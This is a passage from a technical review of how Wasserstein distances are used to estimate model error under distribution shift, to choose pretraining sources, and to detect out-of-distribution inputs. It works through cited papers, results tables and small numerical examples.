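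No other distribution of labels is closer to the outputs, so average confidence gives the lowest error estimate that any choice of labels could give. Suppose half the target images show cats and half show dogs, but they are so blurred that the model labels every one "dog" with 90% confidence. Average confidence estimates an error of 10%, but the true error is 50%. The model predicts 100% dogs when only 50% of the images show dogs, a gap that Lu and colleagues call pseudo-label shift. They found that average confidence was further from the true accuracy when this shift was larger.

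COT replaces the predicted labels with the labels of the source data:

estimated error = the minimum, over all couplings, of Σ Pᵢⱼ (1 − the model's probability of label j for input i)

If the source was also half cats and half dogs, COT must match half of the outputs to "cat", each at a distance of 0.9, and the other half to "dog", each at a distance of 0.1. The average is 0.5, which is the true error. COT needs only the class proportions of the source data, not the images.

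The estimate is never lower than the one from average confidence. If the class proportions are the same in source and target, it is also at least half the pseudo-label shift, however badly calibrated the model is. This is because some outputs must move to a label other than the model's top choice, and that label's probability can't be above one half.

COT can still underestimate the error when mistakes cancel out. Suppose the model labels half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats, always with 90% confidence. The predicted class proportions are correct, so COT estimates an error of 10%, although the true error is again 50%. COT can also overestimate the error when the true class proportions change. If the target is 90% dogs and the model is certain and correct about every image, COT must move 40% of the outputs from "dog" to "cat", so it estimates a 40% error when the true error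 is zero.

### Counting instead of averaging

Lu and colleagues also use an idea from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), which estimates a model's error with average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of held-out source examples. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that 10% of those examples fall below it. If 35% of the target examples fall below the same threshold, ATC estimates that the model is wrong on 35% of them. Another version of ATC uses entropy instead of confidence.

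COTT (COT with thresholding) estimates target error by applying a threshold to transport costs. It sets the threshold so that the share of held-out source examples with a higher cost equals the known source error, then reports the share of target examples above it as the estimate. Thresholding helps because even a model that does very badly on the target is often extremely confident about many examples, and their near-zero costs pull the average cost down.

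The following figures are the average gaps between the estimated and true error, in percentage points. ATC is the entropy version.

| Dataset and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, new collections of images | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object within each class | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
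| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT beat average confidence on all 17 of the paper's comparisons, as one would expect if models are mostly overconfident. COTT usually did better than COT. The largest errors are for new kinds of object within a familiar class, such as when a model trained on golden retrievers as "dog" is tested on huskies. On some Nonliving-26 shifts, ATC estimated an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%.

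The results differed on the two text datasets, where the model was DistilBERT, a small language model. ATC did best on the Amazon reviews, and COTT was the worst of the four methods on CivilComments, where it overestimated the error because the class proportions had changed. In a separate test on the image datasets, Lu and colleagues deliberately changed the class proportions slightly, and COT or COTT still had the smallest estimation error in 12 of 13 comparisons.

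COT also needs more data than ATC, because it estimates a distance between distributions. In the earlier paper, COT worked best with at least ten target images per class and did badly with one or two. Sample size barely affected ATC.

These results support a Wasserstein distance on outputs, which isn't the same as one on latent vectors. COT avoids the problems of rescaled and ignored features, because neither affects the output probabilities. But it makes the stronger assumption that the class proportions are known.

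### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Garg and colleagues prove that every method of this kind needs some assumption about the shift. Even with complete knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the target input distribution, one can calculate an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if that knowledge and the assumptions together determine the target labels (or their probabilities, where the same input can have different labels). If two different labelling rules are both consistent with what is known and assumed, a classifier that follows the first rule where they disagree will be more accurate if the first rule is true than if the second is. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

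The paper illustrates this with two ordinary kinds of shift that can produce the same unlabelled data. For a numerical version, suppose a classifier calls a patient ill if a scan shows a shadow. In the source hospital, half of the patients are ill, and a shadow appears in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. So 60% of the scans have a shadow, and the classifier's error is 20%. In a new hospital, only 36% of the scans have a shadow.

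One explanation is that fewer patients are ill but the illness looks the same on a scan. Then 10% of the patients must be ill, and the error is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30% = 28%. Another is that a shadow means the same as before, so 75% of patients with one are ill, as are 12.5% of patients without one. Then the error is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%. The classifier has become worse in the first case and better in the second, but W1 between the hospitals is 0.24 in both, counting a shadow as 1 and no shadow as 0.

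Taking a larger distance as a sign of lower accuracy therefore assumes that the relation between features and labels stays roughly the same, or at least doesn't change in a way that doesn't show in the features. It also assumes that the data have moved towards inputs on which the model does worse. The risk bounds don't justify this second assumption, because they only limit how much the risk can change.

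ATC assumes that the threshold from the source still separates the right share of examples on the target. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a toy problem with two features. One feature determines the label. The other is only correlated with the label, and the strength of that correlation changes between source and target. The classifier uses both. If the range of the first feature also shrinks on the target, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

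They also tested whether labelled examples of one kind of shift help with another. On Living-17, a dataset of animal images, they used shifted images of familiar kinds of animal to fit a line relating the drop in average confidence to accuracy, then applied it to unfamiliar kinds within the same classes. The line reduced the average error of the estimates from 24.4 percentage points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any fitting. Although this test used a difference in confidence rather than a Wasserstein distance, turning a TETOT score into an accuracy requires the same kind of line, and there is no obvious reason why that line would carry over better.

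### A shift can be obvious and harmless

Even when the labelling rule hasn't changed, a measure of the difference between two datasets may react to differences that don't affect the model much. *Revealing Distribution Discrepancy by Sampling Transfer in Unlabeled Data* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested several measures for this problem. It didn't test the Wasserstein distance, but the problem applies there too.

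They repeatedly compared two samples of 1,000 images from the training data, then a training sample with a test sample. The AUROC shows how reliably a measure gives a higher value to the training-test comparison than to the training-training one. On PACS, with one domain for training and the other three for testing, the four existing measures had AUROCs between 94.6% and 100%. They nearly always detected the shift, even though the models' accuracies ranged from 74.3% to 94.7%. One measure, R-Div, also detected added noise almost perfectly at every level from slight to severe, while accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

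An AUROC near 100% means that the shifted data are nearly always further away than new training data would be. The size of that distance may still correlate with accuracy, as TETOT's did on corrupted images, so the measure may still help predict accuracy. The high AUROC is a problem mainly for people who reject a model whenever they detect a shift.

The paper's own measure, importance divergence (I-Div), takes the model's errors into account. It uses the model's features to estimate how much more common each training example would be in the test data. This gives each training example a weight, which is 1 if the example is equally common in both. I-Div is then the average, over the training examples, of

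|weight − 1| × the model's loss on the example

The full weight also includes a factor for label changes. Its true value is unknown, so the method chooses one that makes the estimate converge quickly. On PACS, I-Div's AUROC was between 39.7% and 49.5%, so it didn't treat the new domains as different. On images with added noise, it rose as accuracy fell.

However, I-Div can only count errors that the model already makes on the training data. If the training loss is close to zero everywhere, I-Div is close to zero for any test data, provided the weights aren't extreme. It also failed on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. The network's accuracy dropped sharply as the alterations grew, but I-Div's AUROC stayed low, so someone using I-Div to check the network would have received no warning that it was failing. Zhao and colleagues consider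 the low AUROC reasonable, because people can't see the difference between the images either, and they conclude that the network should become more robust.

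## Does it show which source is worth fine-tuning from?

The risk bounds for frozen transfer don't cover fine-tuning, but a network that has already learned from similar data plausibly starts closer to a good solution. Pretraining on a large dataset takes a lot of compute, so someone with ten candidate sources would like to know which is best without pretraining on all of them.

### The nearest-source rule

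Cui, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Fine-Grained Categorization and Domain-Specific Transfer Learning*, proposed fine-tuning from the source with the smallest W1 distance to the target. Their targets were seven fine-grained tasks, such as telling apart 200 species of bird or 196 models of car. Their sources were ImageNet and iNaturalist (iNat), which has 675,170 photographs of 5,089 kinds of plants, animals and other organisms.

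The rule uses features from one fixed encoder, a ResNet-101, and the class-average distance that Sorkhei and colleagues later tested. For ImageNet and the 200 bird species, averaging reduces the cost matrix from about 7.7 billion entries to 200,000, but it discards the spread of each class. It also requires target labels to determine which images to average together.

To test the rule, Cui and colleagues trained an Inception-v3 network from scratch on each source and fine-tuned it on each target. On the 200 bird species, accuracy was 89.3% after pretraining on iNat and 82.8% after ImageNet. On the 120 dog breeds, it was 78.5% after iNat and 84.2% after ImageNet. The distances were consistent with both results, since the classes nearest to the birds were mostly in iNat and those nearest to the dogs were mostly in ImageNet. Food101 was the exception among the seven targets, with accuracy between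 88.4% and 88.8% for every source. Cui and colleagues attribute this to its 750 training images per class, which leave little room for pretraining to improve accuracy.

A network pretrained on the two sources combined (6,089 classes) scored between the networks pretrained on each source alone, both on birds and on dogs. Cui and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each source class to each target and kept the nearest classes. One selection of 585 classes gave an average accuracy of 89.2% over the seven targets, against 87.8% for all 6,089. However, they decided by hand how many classes to take for each target (400 for each of the two bird datasets, but only 50 for cars), so the improvement isn't due to the distance alone.

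Judging source classes one at a time can also pick the wrong ones. Suppose the target has three equally common classes at the corners of a triangle whose sides have length 1. A source class at the centre is 0.58 from every corner, while a source class at one corner is 0, 1 and 1 from the three corners, an average of 0.67. The rule therefore ranks the central class higher, although source classes at all three corners would together be at distance 0 from the target.

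Other researchers also have to use a different encoder. Cui and colleagues trained theirs on JFT, an internal Google dataset about 300 times the size of ImageNet, and *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (2020) notes that neither the dataset nor the trained network is available. One alternative is to compute the features with the source model. The distance is then based on the network that will be fine-tuned, but each source model's features have their own scale, so the distances need to be normalised before they can be compared across sources.

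### Choosing source classes together

Goyal and Edwards solve the triangle problem by choosing all the classes at once. Their method, WaSS, weights the source classes to bring the weighted source as close as possible to the target. In the ordinary transport problem, each source image has a fixed mass. In WaSS, each image in a class of n images has mass w/n, where the class weight w is an unknown. The problem remains a linear programme, so one calculation finds both the weights and the coupling. In the triangle example, each corner class gets a weight of 1/3 and the central class gets zero.

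The researchers tested WaSS by splitting datasets into three target classes and the remaining source classes. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 supplied the features. They trained a small network on the weighted source classes, then retrained only its last layer on a few labelled target images. With T-shirts, trousers and pullovers as the target, WaSS kept dresses, shirts and coats, and dropped bags and all the shoes.

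WaSS had the highest accuracy of six methods in 13 of 16 splits. Its accuracy averaged 66.8%, against 64.0% for giving every source class equal weight. This is some of the most direct evidence for the distance, because the target stays the same while the source changes. But the advantage is small, and in one of the 13 splits it was only 0.04 percentage points. The ResNet-50 had also been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many animals and vehicles like those in the targets, so training on the selected classes was only a second round of pretraining.

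In two of its three failures, equal weights did better. Goyal and Edwards suggest that sampling error caused the failures. A search over weights can favour a class because its sample happens to lie near the target sample, and this error matters most when nearly equal weights would have been best.

### Gain is easier to predict than accuracy

Sorkhei and colleagues ran the largest test of the class-average distance, comparing 23 metrics on 16 datasets in over 42,000 experiments. They changed the domain and the task together, and also changed each one separately. To change only the domain, they used the six styles of DomainNet, which all have the same 345 classes. To change only the task, they pretrained on ImageNet, then removed more and more classes from three target datasets.

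They also added a simple nearest-neighbour test on the target labels for comparison. It sets aside a fifth of the target's training images and classifies each one by the 200 most similar images among the rest, using the pretrained network's features. The accuracy is the score. To predict the gain, they run the test again with features from a randomly initialised network and use the relative difference between the two accuracies as the score.

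As before, a positive weighted tau means that the prediction went in the right direction, which for the distance means that nearer targets tended to do better. These are the averages:

| What changes | Outcome | Class-average W1 | OTCE | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and task | Final accuracy | −0.31 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Domain and task | Gain | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Domain only | Final accuracy | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
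| Domain only | Gain | 0.54 | −0.46 | 0.59 |
| Task only | Final accuracy | −0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Task only | Gain | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The task-only rows show why the distance can predict gain and accuracy in opposite directions. Removing classes makes a task easier, which raises accuracy and leaves less for pretraining to add, so the gain falls. It also increases the distance, because the source mass has to move into a smaller part of the feature space. For example, if the source and target share ten equally common classes at 0, 1, …, 9, W1 is 0. If the target keeps only the classes at 0 and 1, W1 is 4. In these rows, a larger distance therefore almost always comes with a smaller gain and a higher accuracy, and the number of classes could explain both patterns.

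The number of classes could also explain much of the 0.59 for gain when domain and task both change. Gain has a tau of −0.63 with the inverse of the number of classes, so predicting a larger gain for tasks with more classes would have worked about as well as using the distance.

The domain-only experiment rules out this explanation, because every target has 345 classes. The distance still had an average tau of 0.54 with gain, so it gives some indication of how much pretraining helps. The seven values in this average ranged from 0.15 to 0.82, and each came from ranking only five or six targets. The average tau with final accuracy was close to zero. Some styles are harder than others for reasons unrelated to their distance from the source. Suppose pretraining lifts accuracy from 30% to 45% on a hard style nearby and from 60% to 70% on an easy style further away. The nearer style gains more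 (0.33 versus 0.14), but its final accuracy is lower.

Including label information made the predictions less stable. OTCE, which does this, predicted gain better than the plain Wasserstein distance when both domain and task changed, but its tau with gain was −0.46 when only the domain changed.

The nearest-neighbour test did at least as well as both in every row, unsurprisingly, since it directly measures how well the pretrained features separate the target classes. Both the test and the class-average distance need target labels, but the test also needs a network already pretrained on each candidate source. The distance needs only one encoder, so it can help someone decide which data to pretrain on, as Cui and colleagues did.

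### Ranking targets is a different problem from choosing a source

Each correlation in the table ranks several targets for one source. Someone choosing a source has the opposite problem, with one target and several sources. The two can have opposite answers, as in this example:

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy target | distance 1, error 0.20 | distance 2, error 0.10 |
| Hard target | distance 5, error 0.60 | distance 6, error 0.50 |

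Choosing the nearest source is wrong for both targets, because the more distant source gives the lower error. The distance does rank the two targets correctly for each source, since the nearer target has the lower error.

*Beyond Wasserstein Proximity* (Verbii, Killinkarov and Yafarov, 2026) expresses this with the law of total covariance. The covariance of distance and error over all pairs equals the average covariance within a target, which matters when choosing a source, plus the covariance between each target's average distance and its average error. In the example, the first part is −0.025 and the second is 0.4. Their sum, 0.375, is positive only because the hard target is also far from both sources.

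### Why a more distant source can be better

Verbii and colleagues also give a simple regression problem in which moving the source away from the target reduces the error. The source and target inputs both follow normal distributions with mean 0, with standard deviation a for the source and 1 for the target. In both, the output is the input times the same unknown slope, plus random noise.

Pretraining estimates the slope from n source examples. Fine-tuning then takes K gradient steps on the target, each of which shrinks the remaining error in the slope by a factor of 1 − η, where η is the step size. The W2 distance between the inputs is |a − 1|, and the expected target error beyond the unavoidable noise is

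(1 − η)^(2K) × noise variance / (a²(n − 2))

The a² in the denominator is there because widely spread points fix the slope of a line better than points bunched together. With 12 source examples, a noise variance of 1, and five steps with η = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Source standard deviation | W2 from the target | Expected excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.139 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
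| 3 | 2 | 0.004 |

The source identical to the target has nine times the excess error of the one at distance 2. The sources with standard deviations 0.5 and 1.5 are equally far from the target, but the first has nine times the excess error of the second. Excess error falls with distance when the source is wider than the target and rises with distance when it is narrower.

The result also assumes that source and target share the same slope and that fine-tuning is short. If the slopes differed, training on a wide source would just give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. With 50 fine-tuning steps instead of five, the excess error would be below 0.0002 for all four sources, and the choice of source would hardly matter. This resembles Food101, where plentiful target data made the sources nearly interchangeable.

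### An experiment on cryptocurrency prices

Verbii and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real data, forecasting how much the prices of ten cryptocurrencies would fluctuate over the next five days. They trained six kinds of network on each currency for 40 passes through the data, then fine-tuned each network on every other currency for ten passes. For each target, they compared the three nearest of the nine possible sources with the three farthest.

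They measured the distance by applying the Gaussian formula for W2 to 30-day windows of five features, such as daily returns and trading volume. These are the networks' inputs, not their learned features, so the experiment doesn't directly test the distance between latent distributions.

The results are relative to a naive forecast, which assumes that the recent level of fluctuation will continue. An advantage of ten points means the error is lower by a tenth of the naive forecast's error. The figures below are averages over the ten currencies.

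| Network | Advantage of the farthest sources over the nearest | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20.90 | 14.64 to 35.21 |
| MLP (a plain fully connected network) | 12.52 | 4.47 to 23.87 |
| DLinear (a linear model) | 8.70 | −0.48 to 21.00 |
| LSTM-16 (a small recurrent network) | 0.94 | −6.27 to 7.28 |
| GRU-32 (another small recurrent network) | −0.90 | −6.16 to 4.90 |
| LSTM (a larger recurrent network) | −2.00 | −8.33 to 3.25 |

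The farthest sources were clearly better for two networks, and the other four results are inconclusive. A few currencies can dominate these averages. With DLinear, the nearest sources did better than an average source on eight of the ten targets, but large losses on the other two made their overall effect negative.

The Transformer and the MLP, which benefited most, were also the worst forecasters. Even with sources chosen by a trial on later data, their mean squared errors were 1.08 and 1.22, compared with 0.77 for GRU-32 and 0.85 for a simple regression on recent returns. Someone who wanted good forecasts would therefore use a recurrent network, for which the distance made no clear difference.

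The experiment also doesn't show that the mechanism from the regression example produced these results. Five of the currencies had 1,062 training windows each and one had only 87, so the length of a source's history may have mattered as well as its distance. All the results come from one test period of about seven months. They show that the nearest source isn't always the best, but they aren't enough to recommend choosing the farthest.

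Trying the sources out was more dependable. Verbii and colleagues fine-tuned from every source, measured the errors over the four months before the test period, and kept the best three. This beat a random choice for all six networks, by 3 to 12 points on average. The distance might still reduce this work, because with the MLP and the Transformer, trying only the five farthest sources gave better results than trying five random ones, by about 4 and 6 points. But they made this comparison using networks they had already trained, so it didn't measure any actual saving.

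### Measuring the difficulty along the way

In *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, Gao and Chaudhari trained a small network on each of five groups of CIFAR-100 classes (herbivores, carnivores, flowers and two groups of vehicles) and fine-tuned it on each of the others. They measured difficulty by the length of the path the weights take until validation accuracy reaches 95% of its final value, rather than by accuracy or gain at the end of fine-tuning.

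They compared tables of distances between tasks using a normalised correlation called the Mantel statistic. W2 scored 0.02 against fine-tuning difficulty when computed on pixels and 0.06 when computed on features. The difficulty table scored only 0.36 against itself, so these scores aren't on the usual scale up to 1. Both W2 scores are still close to zero, and neither is statistically significant.

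Their alternative, the coupled transfer distance, uses optimal transport but takes the network into account. It starts with a coupling that pairs source images with target images. For each pair, the network trains on the source image at the start, on an equal blend of the two images and their labels halfway through, and on the target image at the end.

The algorithm measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change along each route. It adds up many small steps, each of length √(2 × Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the predictions before and after. The same change in probability counts for more near certainty. With two classes, a shift from 50% to 60% has length 0.20, while a shift from 89% to 99% has length 0.48. The algorithm uses the lengths as new transport costs to compute a new coupling, and the network repeats the journey. The result usually settles after four or five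 rounds.

Unlike W1 and W2, this distance depends on direction. It was 0.18 from MNIST's handwritten digits to CIFAR-10's photographs, and 0.06 in the other direction. It was also smaller for a larger network, which fits the common experience that larger models transfer more easily.

The coupled transfer distance scored 0.14 against difficulty on the five tasks, better than W2 but well below 0.36, and five tasks give only 20 ordered pairs. Difficulty also depends on the network. When Gao and Chaudhari measured it with a larger network, the new table of difficulties scored only 0.21 against the old one, so a distance that ignores the network couldn't have matched both well. But the coupled transfer distance requires training the network several times on the way from source to target, so it is no longer a low-compute substitute for fine-tuning.

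### Feature overlap and task complexity

*Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Gao, 2026) proposes replacing distances with two other quantities. The first is the feature overlap rate, the share of the target features' squared length that lies in directions the source features also use. If the source uses only the first coordinate, a target vector (3, 4) has an overlap of 9/25, or 0.36. A target far from the source can still have an overlap of 1 if it differs only along directions the source uses. The second quantity, effective task complexity, is the entropy of the target's division into clusters. It is highest when the target consists of many equally common subtasks.

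Gao tested these measures on six pairs of language tasks, such as going from detecting duplicate questions to detecting paraphrases. Gao trained a BERT model on each source task and tested it on the target task without further training, so the results are evidence about frozen transfer, although the paper discusses transfer learning in general. According to the paper, overlap and complexity together explain 83% of the variance in target error, while W2 explains only 9%.

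The paper's own data contradict the figure for W2. The six W2 values run from 0.28 to 0.35 and rank the six target errors correctly except for one neighbouring pair. A straight line through these points explains about 92% of the variance, compared with about 94% for overlap alone and about 96% for complexity alone on the same data. With six points, there is no meaningful difference between the three.

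The complexity values are also puzzling. Gao sets the number of clusters equal to the number of target labels, and two clusters can have an entropy of at most 1 bit (0.69 nats), yet three of the four pairs with two-label targets have values between 1.04 and 1.18. The proof of the accompanying bound also has a gap, because it replaces the square root of (1 − overlap) with the smaller (1 − overlap). At an overlap of 0.75, the penalty should be proportional to 0.5, but the bound uses 0.25.

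The idea that a target's internal complexity matters is still sensible and fits the results of Sorkhei and colleagues. But these six pairs don't show that overlap predicts transfer better than the Wasserstein distance does.

### Combining several distances

Someone who has already run transfers can use them to learn which measures to trust. *DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for time-series datasets, such as electricity use or road traffic. Its candidate measures include a Gaussian Wasserstein distance and several that compare the shapes of typical series. It standardises each measure, learns its weight from the forecasting errors of past transfers, and adjusts the weighted sum according to how the measures rank the targets.

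Checking the Wasserstein distance against another measure can help. In one of their examples, it put datasets of Covid deaths, quarterly tourism and other quarterly figures close together, though they have little in common. Two of the other measures did the same, but a third, maximum mean discrepancy, kept them apart.

The learned combination raised the average correlation with forecasting error by about 10% on held-out data. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is best for every task. Their training objective mostly rewards ranking the targets correctly for each source, so their result, like Sorkhei and colleagues', is only indirect evidence about choosing a source for a given target.

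### A Wasserstein distance between weights

*Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) uses a Wasserstein-based transferability score that compares a network's weights before and after brief training, rather than comparing datasets. The pretrained network labels the target images with its own predictions, then trains on these labels for two passes through the data. The score is the negative of W1 between the old and new distributions of weight values, so a network whose weights barely change gets a high score.

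This needs no target labels, but treating the weights as a distribution ignores where each one is in the network. If training swapped the values of two weights, the network could behave differently, but the distance would be 0.

Kazemi and colleagues used the score to rank 11 network architectures trained on the same source. With ImageNet as the source and full fine-tuning, its weighted tau averaged 0.46 over the targets, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for three scores that use target labels. It came first with two of the four smaller sources, CIFAR-100 and Caltech101. When they trained only the head, it averaged 0.39 over all five sources, just above the best competing score's 0.37.

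That is a respectable result for a method that uses no labels. The result supports choosing the architecture whose weights move least in a trial run, a measure closer to Gao and Chaudhari's path length than to a distance between latent distributions.

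## How is it used to detect out-of-distribution inputs?

An OOD detector can test a whole batch or each input separately. The Wasserstein distance suits batches because a batch is a small distribution. For a single input, the distance reduces to a much simpler quantity that can be misleading, so most published methods for single inputs compare other things instead of comparing the input with the latent distribution.

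### Testing a batch

Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, treat detection as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the batch comes from the training distribution P. The alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. For a batch of m inputs, the test statistic is

T = √m × W(P, batch)

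where W is W1 or W2. If T exceeds a threshold, the test declares the batch OOD. To set the threshold, Caron and colleagues repeatedly hold back part of the training data, measure its distance from the rest, and take the value that only a share α of these distances exceeds. A permutation test could do the same job. With α = 5%, a monitor that tests one batch an hour will raise about 36 false alarms a month.

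The convergence guarantee concerns the test's power, the probability of detecting a real shift. If √m × W(P, Q) grows without limit as the batch grows, the power approaches 1. If it shrinks to zero, the power is no higher than α, so the test does no better than raising alarms at random. If it approaches a constant, the power generally settles between α and 1.

For example, suppose P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, so W1 is 0.02. With m = 100 tosses, √m × W1 is 0.2, and a test with α = 5% detects the biased coin about 7% of the time. With m = 10,000 tosses, √m × W1 is 2, and the test detects it about 98% of the time.

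Caron and colleagues interpret their result to mean that OOD data are identifiable when P and Q hardly overlap. That condition matters when a detector has to judge each input alone, but it is too strict for batches. The distributions of the two coins overlap almost completely, so one toss is not enough to identify the coin, but 10,000 tosses are.

They also state that no test can detect shifts for which √m × W(P, Q) shrinks to zero. This is true of many smooth distributions, such as Gaussians with slightly different means, but not in general. For example, if every training input is exactly 0 and every input in the new batch is 1/m, then √m × W1 is 1/√m, which shrinks to zero, but checking for nonzero values will still detect the shift every time.

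The proof of the guarantee also assumes that √m times the sampling error stays bounded, but in more than two dimensions the sampling error can shrink much more slowly than 1/√m. When it does, the proof covers only shifts that are large compared with the sampling error.

The experiment avoids this problem by using only two latent dimensions. Caron and colleagues generated 500 training examples with 100 features each from two hidden factors. They fitted a model to estimate these factors and used the Gaussian formula to compute distances between the estimates. They then shifted the latent mean of half of the 100 test batches by up to one standard deviation. As the shift grew, AUROC rose to about 95% for the Wasserstein distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence and a symmetric version of that divergence. The experiment therefore supports testing in batches, but gives no reason to prefer the Wasserstein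 distance.

### A few bad inputs in a good batch

Often only part of a batch is OOD. If a share δ of the inputs comes from Q and the rest from P, duality gives

W1(P, mixture) = δ × W1(P, Q)

because the difference between the averages of any function shrinks by exactly the factor δ. If one scan in a hundred comes from a faulty scanner, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be for a batch made up entirely of such scans. That is easily lost in sampling error. Even when the test does raise an alarm, the distance alone doesn't show which scans caused it.

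A batch test doesn't have to use optimal transport. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds up a complicated probability distribution from simple ones. Each input gets a list of probabilities from selected parts of the circuit, and the test measures the distance between the average list for the batch and the average for the training data. For a batch of T inputs, the threshold is

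√(trace(Σ)/T + (z/T) × √(2 trace(Σ²)))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the lists in the training data and z is 1.645 for α = 5%. The first term is the squared distance that sampling error alone produces on average, and the second allows for its variation. With 100 independent entries of variance 1 and a batch of 100, the threshold is 1.11, of which nearly all is the average sampling error. The formula makes shuffling unnecessary, but the test cannot detect a shift that leaves the averages unchanged, whereas the Wasserstein distance can.

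### A single input has only one coupling

Since a single input x has only one coupling with the source, W2² is the average squared distance from x to the source points. If μ is the source mean, this splits into two parts:

W2² = ‖x − μ‖² + average of ‖xᵢ − μ‖²

The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean average to zero. The second part is the spread of the source, which is the same for every x. Ranking inputs by W2 is therefore the same as ranking them by their distance from the source mean, even though the calculation uses every source point. For the source {0, 1, 3} and an input at 4, the two parts are 64/9 and 14/9, so W2² is 26/3.

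Suppose the source points lie evenly on a ring of radius 1. Their mean is the centre, where there is no training data. W2² is 1 for an input at the centre and 2 for an input on the ring, so the detector scores the centre as more normal than the training data. Any threshold low enough to flag the centre also flags the whole ring. Switching to W1 doesn't help, because the average distance is 1 from the centre and about 1.27 from a point on the ring.

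Real features can have the same problem. A classifier's final features tend to cluster around one centre per class, which can leave the overall mean in the empty space between the clusters. An unfamiliar object whose features fall in that space would get a low OOD score.

Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this by measuring the distance from x to the closest training points, or to the k-th closest. In the ring example, this distance is about 0 for a point on the ring and 1 for the centre, as it should be.

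Mahalanobis detectors measure the distance from x to the nearest class mean, after rescaling the features so that directions in which classes vary a lot count for less. Scoring x by its smallest W2² to any class would give much the same result. If the rescaled classes all have the same spread, W2² from x to each class is the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant shared by all classes, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

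### WOOD: comparing predictions with labels

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *WOOD*, measure the Wasserstein distance from the classifier's output probabilities to each possible label, and use the smallest as the OOD score. A label puts all its mass on one class, so again there is only one coupling. In the simpler version, moving mass to a different class costs 1 and leaving it in place costs 0. Only the mass on other classes has to move, so the distance to a label is 1 minus the probability of its class, as in confidence optimal transport (COT). The smallest distance is

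score = 1 − the highest class probability

This ranks inputs exactly as the standard baseline does, which simply uses the classifier's confidence in its top class.

In the other version, the transport costs depend on the output, and the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), that is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46, against 0.3 in the simpler version. The two versions can rank outputs differently. The output (0.55, 0.45, 0) scores higher than (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the simpler version (0.45 against 0.40), but lower in this one (0.495 against 0.56). Neither version requires solving a transport problem, although Wang and colleagues use Sinkhorn's algorithm for both.

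What WOOD adds is its training loss. The classifier trains on labelled in-distribution images and unlabelled OOD images together, with the loss

cross-entropy on the in-distribution images − β × average OOD score on the OOD images

Minimising this pushes the predictions for OOD images towards equal probabilities for all classes, where both scores reach their maximum (0.9 for ten classes). Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used ten OOD images for every 50 in-distribution ones.

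The usual measure besides AUROC is FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD data, WOOD's FPR95 was 0.05%, against 18.7% for a Mahalanobis detector and 15.9% for ODIN, which adjusts the inputs and output probabilities of a trained classifier. However, WOOD was apparently trained on images from the same OOD datasets it was tested on, since the paper names no separate source of OOD training images. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it detects kinds of OOD data that were absent from its training.

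Caron and colleagues also scored each output separately, but by its Wasserstein distance from equal probabilities. With handwritten digits as the training data and clothing as the OOD data, this score had an AUROC of 85.3%, against 84.8% for entropy, 84.5% for Kullback-Leibler divergence and 79.9% for top-class confidence. In its usual direction, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal probabilities is a constant minus the entropy, so those two should have had the same AUROC, but they differed by 0.3 points. The Wasserstein score's lead of 0.5 points over entropy is therefore too small to mean much.

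### Can one feature vector be a distribution?

Gao, He and Pu (*Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function*, 2025) propose a score called OTOD that needs no training data at test time. They scale the feature vector to length 1, treat it as a distribution, and compute its W1 distance to a "mean vector" and to the zero vector. The feature score is the negative of the smaller distance. They compute scores in the same way for the logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) and the probabilities, then average all three to get OTOD.

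The scaling makes the squares of the entries add up to 1, not the entries themselves, and logits can be negative, so the scaled vector isn't a probability distribution. The zero vector has no mass, so no coupling with it exists.

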